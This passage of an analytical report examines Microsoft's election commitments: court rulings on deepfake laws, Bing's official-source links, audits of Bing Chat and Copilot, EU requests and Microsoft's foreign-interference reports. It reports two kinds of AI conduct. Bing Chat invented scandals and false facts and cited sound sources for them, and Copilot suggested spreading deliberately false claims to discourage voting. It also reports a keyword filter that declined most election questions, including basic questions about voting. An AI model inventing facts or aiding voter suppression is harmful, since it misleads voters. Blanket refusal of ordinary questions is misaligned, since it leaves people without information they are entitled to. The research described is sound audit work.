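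Klobuchar replied that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted the bill narrowly to survive in court, and that Hawley would not support anything radical. She pointed to the bill's exceptions for satire and news, and to 18 states that had already passed laws on AI in elections. The state laws show that the idea had support in both parties, but not that it is constitutional.

Fischer exaggerated the risk to ordinary editing, which the bill's second test mostly protects. But the bill is broad in another way, because it has no exception for candidates who make deepfakes of themselves. If a candidate used AI to deliver a speech in Spanish in their own cloned voice, viewers might believe the candidate had really spoken those words. Only the candidate, however, could bring the private lawsuit.

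The California law, AB 2839, is the closest test of these arguments. Its challengers included Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, and the satirical site The Babylon Bee. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of the law in October 2024. His *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025) permanently barred the state from enforcing the law against the plaintiffs.

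Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the New Hampshire robocall as an example of the danger. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means available, and he found that AB 2839 did not. The federal bill differs from it in several ways that matter to his reasoning:

| | California's AB 2839 | S. 1213 |
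|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Any recipient, among others | The candidate concerned |
| Satire | Allowed with a label | Allowed without a label |
| Harm | "Reasonably likely" to hurt a candidate or undermine confidence in the result | No harm required |
| Period | 120 days before an election to 60 days after | No time limit |

Mendez thought the law departed most from traditional limits on speech in its almost unlimited right to sue, which he suggested restricting to candidates who had actually suffered harm. He wrote that a compulsory label on satire "would kill the joke". He also found the harm test vague, because the same video might please some voters and offend others, and one-sided, because it did not cover flattering fakes. The federal bill avoids most of these faults. Klobuchar said that the Harris parody would be legal under her bill, whereas California's lawyer took no position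 on whether AB 2839 covered it.

Other parts of the ruling would count against the federal bill. The bill has no time limit and does not require proof that anyone suffered harm, and Mendez thought defamation suits, fact-checking and counterspeech were less restrictive alternatives. He suggested that a ban on false statements about the time, place or manner of voting would be easier to defend, but the federal bill does not cover most such statements. For example, a cloned voice of an election official giving the wrong polling date would usually fall outside it. The bill would probably stand a better chance than AB 2839, but a court could still strike it down.

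Other states have also lost in court. A federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026 for violating the First and Fourteenth Amendments, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Another ruled against Montana's law in September 2026, according to Hansen, in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. The Montana case concerned campaign material that showed three candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun buttons, according to KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026). Montana's law applied only in the 60 days before an election, so a short time limit may not be enough for a ban to survive in court.

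Mendez also struck down AB 2655, a California law that required large platforms to block election deepfakes, but that ruling is less relevant as a precedent. *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos* (Adams, 2025) reported that he struck the law down because federal law overrode it. Legal Newsline notes that he did not decide the First Amendment arguments.

Texas still has its 2019 ban, which covers only fabricated videos distributed within 30 days of an election with intent to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result. Powers Gardner and Cleland consider it a better model, but acknowledge that it has not faced a challenge like California's. They also note that courts have generally accepted disclosure rules more readily than bans. In July 2024, Klobuchar offered the Senate a separate bill requiring disclaimers on political ads substantially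 generated by AI, but Fischer blocked it the same day. House members introduced a new *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* in July 2026.

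## Election information for voters: Bing and the foreign interference reports

The fifth step, which Microsoft could carry out without Congress, was meant to give voters election information through Bing and reports on foreign influence from MTAC. The plan for Bing left out the chatbot Microsoft had added to the search engine nine months earlier, which is the subject of most of the outside evidence.

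### What Bing's partners were to supply

Smith and Hutson promised that searches about election administration would "surface reputable sites". They named three new partners and two existing ones, but did not say what each would contribute. Microsoft later explained only one of these roles, telling Senator Warner in 2024 that the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED) had given Bing the addresses of the official election websites for every US state and territory.

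With that list, someone who asks Bing how to register to vote in Ohio should see a link to the state's own page ahead of news articles, campaign sites and sites that only look official. Election officials supply the list, so Microsoft doesn't have to judge which site is real. The company does not appear to have published which searches bring up these links or how prominently Bing shows them.

The other partners deal with news. Smith and Hutson wrote that Bing would work with EFE, a Spanish news agency, and Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, to promote trusted news sources around the world. Bing's existing partners included NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, and ClaimReview, a tagging format that helps search engines find and label fact-checks. Bing could use all four to rank or label news stories, but no known record shows what EFE or Reporters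 Without Borders supplied.

For the June 2024 European Parliament election, Microsoft added banners and links to official Parliament sources in all 24 official EU languages. The evidence for this and for the US links is Microsoft's own account. Nobody outside the company seems to have measured how often an ordinary Bing search led a voter to an official site.

### The "Check. Recheck. Vote." campaign

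Microsoft also ran a public awareness campaign, "Check. Recheck. Vote.", first in the 27 EU countries and later in Britain, France and the United States. It warned people about deepfakes and pointed them to official voting information. An online quiz, "Real or Not", showed how hard it is to recognise an AI-generated image by eye.

In September 2024, Smith told the Senate that the campaign had reached more than 350 million people outside the United States and produced almost three million "engagements", a term he did not define. That is fewer than one engagement per hundred people reached. Masterson later told the Brennan Center that, in the United States, the campaign had produced more than 30 million impressions and more than 20,000 visits to official election websites. An impression is a single display of a message, so one person can account for many.

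The number of visits is the most useful of these figures because it measures how often voters reached an official source. But there was about one visit for every 1,500 impressions, in a country where more than 150 million people voted, and some visitors would have found the site anyway. The figure covers only the campaign. Bing's search results may have sent far more people to the same sites, but Microsoft published no number for them.

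### The chatbot in the same search engine

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023 and renamed it Copilot late that year. It turns a user's question into a web search, takes passages from the pages it finds, and uses a language model from OpenAI to write an answer with links. A voter who reads the answer may never open the links, so an official site near the top of the results is little help if the chatbot misreports what the site says.

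The most detailed test of Bing's answers about elections is AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023). AlgorithmWatch is a human rights organisation in Berlin and Zurich, and AI Forensics is a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. They studied the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October 2023 and the Swiss federal election two weeks later. Political scientists, other academics and local journalists helped them write questions that voters might ask about candidates, scandals, polls, party positions and how to vote.

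From 21 August to 2 October 2023, the researchers' software put the questions to Bing Chat through internet connections in Germany and Switzerland, using the chatbot's default settings. It collected 5,759 answers. Thirteen coders then sorted 1,374 of them into three groups:

- **Factual error:** the answer contained a plausible but false statement, or was complete invention.
- **Evasion:** the answer had no factual error, but the chatbot refused, answered a different question, challenged the question, or warned that its information might be incomplete.
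- **Accurate:** the answer had neither problem.

| Language | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

Half of the answers that weren't evasive contained an error. The chatbot did worst in the languages that most voters in these elections speak.

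One of the questions was which candidates were running in Hesse. On 21 August, Bing Chat named Volker Bouffier as the conservative CDU's candidate, although he had retired from politics more than a year earlier. Three days later it gave the right candidates, and a week after that it was wrong again. It answered correctly about one time in five, even though the right names were online throughout. The chatbot also cited reliable sources for false statements. Its wrong answers often cited ch.ch, the Swiss authorities' information site, although the site's information was correct.

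The overall error rate of 31% calls for some caution. A single coder judged most answers and consulted a second only when unsure. Some questions were also likely to produce errors, such as one asking why a named politician faced corruption allegations, so 31% is not the error rate for a typical voter's questions. The study also counted correct answers with a warning attached as evasive, which lowers the accurate share.

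The researchers stopped collecting answers five weeks before Microsoft made its commitments, so the study can't show that the company broke them. But Microsoft could have known about the chatbot's errors, because the researchers shared their first findings with the company in early October. Smith and Hutson still did not mention the chatbot in November. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics criticised the commitments for concentrating on how other people use generative AI and ignoring false information from Microsoft's own products.

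Microsoft replied that it had made significant improvements, that the chatbot now based its answers on the top search results, and that it had corrected some of the examples. It also advised people to choose the chatbot's "Precise" setting for sensitive topics, but left "Balanced" as the default. The researchers then retested the chatbot with the six questions they had shown Microsoft and 14 they had not. Poll figures were more accurate, and the chatbot no longer recommended extremist Telegram channels. But it still matched Swiss candidates with the wrong parties and cantons, and in two of three attempts it invented a scandal about a politician. Microsoft seems to have fixed particular answers rather than the underlying fault.

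### The European Commission's requests

The EU's Digital Services Act places extra duties on search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, including Bing. Under Articles 34 and 35, Microsoft must assess the risks Bing poses, including risks to elections, and take steps to reduce them. Its first transparency report on Bing under the law, published the day before the November 2023 announcement, mentioned Bing Chat once and gave no plan for reducing the chatbot's risks to elections, according to AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics.

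On 14 March 2024 the European Commission asked Microsoft for information about the risks of Copilot and the image generator in Bing. It was not satisfied with the reply, so on 17 May it sent a legally binding request under Article 67(3) of the Digital Services Act for internal documents and data that Microsoft had not disclosed, due by 27 May. The Commission suspected Bing of breaching the Act through false chatbot answers, the spread of deepfakes, and automated manipulation that could mislead voters (European Commission, *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act*, 2024).

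The Commission could fine Microsoft up to 1% of its annual income or worldwide turnover for missing the deadline or for giving an incorrect or misleading reply. If Microsoft missed the deadline, the Commission could also add periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. To pursue the suspected breach itself, the Commission would have had to open formal proceedings. It does not appear to have announced a fine or formal proceedings against Bing over these requests.

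The requests may still have had an effect, because Copilot began to decline many questions about elections that spring. In *(S)elected Moderation*, Romano, Stanusch and colleagues attribute this partly to the Commission and partly to tests that AI Forensics had run with the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur. When the researchers asked Copilot for a strategy to discourage Dutch people from voting in the European election, it offered the slogan "the EU wants to ban our cheese" and suggested spreading "deliberately incorrect information" through anonymous channels.

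### How often Copilot declined

Microsoft's remedy was a filter outside the language model. When the filter detected an election question, it replaced the answer with a stock message saying that Copilot couldn't respond and pointing the user to Bing's search results, where Microsoft had promised to provide official links.

Copilot handled election questions inconsistently in the weeks before the European election. *Don't bother asking AI about the EU elections* (2024), by the German investigative newsroom Correctiv, reports a small test in May in which Copilot gave confused answers about the leading candidates. *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation*, by Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin organisation that supports democratic institutions, found that Copilot refused to answer questions about voting when asked in English and Portuguese, but had improved only partly overall.

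In July 2024, Romano and colleagues measured how often Copilot declined to answer election questions in different languages. They asked it 100 questions about the European and US elections in ten languages, twice each. It declined about half of them. In English it declined 90% of the questions about the European election and 96% of those about the US election, but in German it declined only 28% and 20%. Google's chatbot, Gemini, declined 98 of 100 questions in a smaller test, so Microsoft could probably have done much better.

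Whether Copilot declined a question also depended on its wording. When the researchers varied the name of the European election across five languages, Copilot declined 81% of questions with "European parliamentary" and 62% of those with "Euro". The filter was probably reacting to particular words rather than to the subject of the question.

German voters got more protection in autumn 2024, after outside researchers complained. AlgorithmWatch tested Copilot and other chatbots on three German state elections, two held on 1 September and one on 22 September. *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024) published the first results, and Microsoft replied that it was monitoring the elections to improve its systems. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that Copilot declined about 35% of the questions in August and about 80% later.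 AlgorithmWatch had also reported problems to Google and OpenAI but saw no change in their models.

The filter remained weak on questions about parties and candidates, where a chatbot can invent a scandal, declining as few as 2% in some cases. When Copilot did answer, only about 5 to 10% of its answers had clear factual errors, and 93% included links, mostly to reliable sources. This error rate is hard to compare with the 31% of 2023, because the questions and the coding were different and the filter had by then removed many of the questions that Copilot might have got wrong.

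Microsoft also gave AlgorithmWatch some usage data, which showed that in the four days around each vote, Copilot received a few thousand queries that were probably about the elections. Its mistakes could therefore have reached only a small share of voters, at least in these states.

*Inconsistent and Unreliable*, by Weinmann and Allen for Democracy Reporting International, found that by January 2025, a month before Germany's federal election, Copilot declined all 15 questions about the electoral process in both German and English. It still answered questions about which party to choose. The researchers rated nine of its 14 answers on political topics as biased, mainly because it omitted the positions of left-wing parties. They considered it responsible to decline questions about voting procedure, since a voter who gets no answer will look elsewhere. That is reasonable while the answers are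 unreliable, but it means Microsoft made the chatbot safer for voters mostly by having it decline their questions about voting.

A test before the 2026 US midterms shows that newer chatbots still make such mistakes. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six chatbots in June about voting in ten states. The answers were incomplete, outdated or wrong 29% of the time in English and 45% of the time in Spanish. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered 89% of the English questions accurately and completely. The researchers did not test Copilot. Microsoft has built Copilot on OpenAI's models but adds its own search system and filter, so GPT-5.5's score may not apply to Copilot.

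### The foreign interference reports

Microsoft clearly kept the second half of the fifth promise. After the forecast that accompanied the announcement, MTAC published four more reports on the US election:

| Date | Main findings |
|---|---|
| 17 April 2024 | After a slow start, Russian operations were targeting US support for Ukraine. |
| 8 August 2024 | Activity had grown over six months, first from Russia and then from Iran. |
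| 17 September 2024 | Russian groups had turned against Kamala Harris's campaign, while Iranian groups concentrated on Donald Trump's. |
| 23 October 2024 | Russia was still attacking Harris, an Iranian group had probed election websites in swing states, and Chinese accounts were attacking Republicans in Congress. |

Microsoft also published findings on China's use of AI content in April and on Russian efforts to disrupt the Paris Olympics in June.

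In 2023, MTAC correctly forecast that attackers would steal and leak material. Iranian hackers took documents from Trump's campaign and sent them to US news organisations and to people then associated with Joe Biden's campaign. US agencies also announced the operation, and the Justice Department indicted three members of Iran's Revolutionary Guards over it. The reports also recorded influence campaigns that failed. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), the last of the series, describes a Chinese campaign against Senator Marsha Blackburn that drew almost no response from real users.

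### How much AI mattered

Smith told the Senate in September 2024 that AI had so far been "less impactful than many had feared" in efforts to interfere in that year's elections. He said Microsoft had seen no impactful use of it in the US campaign but did not know what adversaries planned for the 48 days left before the election.

MTAC's October report supports him. Russian accounts spread a video in which an AI-generated imitation of Harris's voice mocked the attempts to assassinate Trump. It received tens of thousands of views on X after a correspondent for RT, a Russian state broadcaster, posted it. A Russian group that MTAC calls Storm-1516 staged another video, without relying on AI, that accused Harris of a hit-and-run. That video received millions of impressions. MTAC concluded that simple techniques had "much more impact and reach" than AI content.

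Two videos are weak evidence for that conclusion, and view counts don't show whether anyone believed the videos or changed their vote. Storm-1516 was also good at distribution, planting supporting stories on its own websites that Russian state media staff then shared. The staged video may have got more views because more people promoted it, rather than because viewers found it more convincing. Even so, this suggests that getting a fake in front of Americans was harder than making it realistic.

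In mid-October, a third video accusing Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, of sexual assault received nearly five million views on X in less than a day. MTAC thought Storm-1516 had probably made it and saw signs of manipulation, but researchers disagreed about what kind and how much. If AI produced it, it would count against MTAC's conclusion, because it was one of the most widely seen fakes of the campaign. Microsoft's blog post on the report, *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence* (2024), makes it less clear which videos used AI. It lists a video accusing Harris of poaching in Zambia among "AI-enhanced deepfake videos", whereas the report describes a staged interview with a man posing as a park ranger.

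Microsoft sells generative AI, so it has an interest in finding that the technology did little harm. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, supports part of Microsoft's account. The office confirmed that Russia was behind the hit-and-run video and that Russian operations used both AI and older methods, but these findings don't show which had more effect. MTAC's reports cover only foreign operations, so they exclude domestic cases like the New Hampshire robocall.
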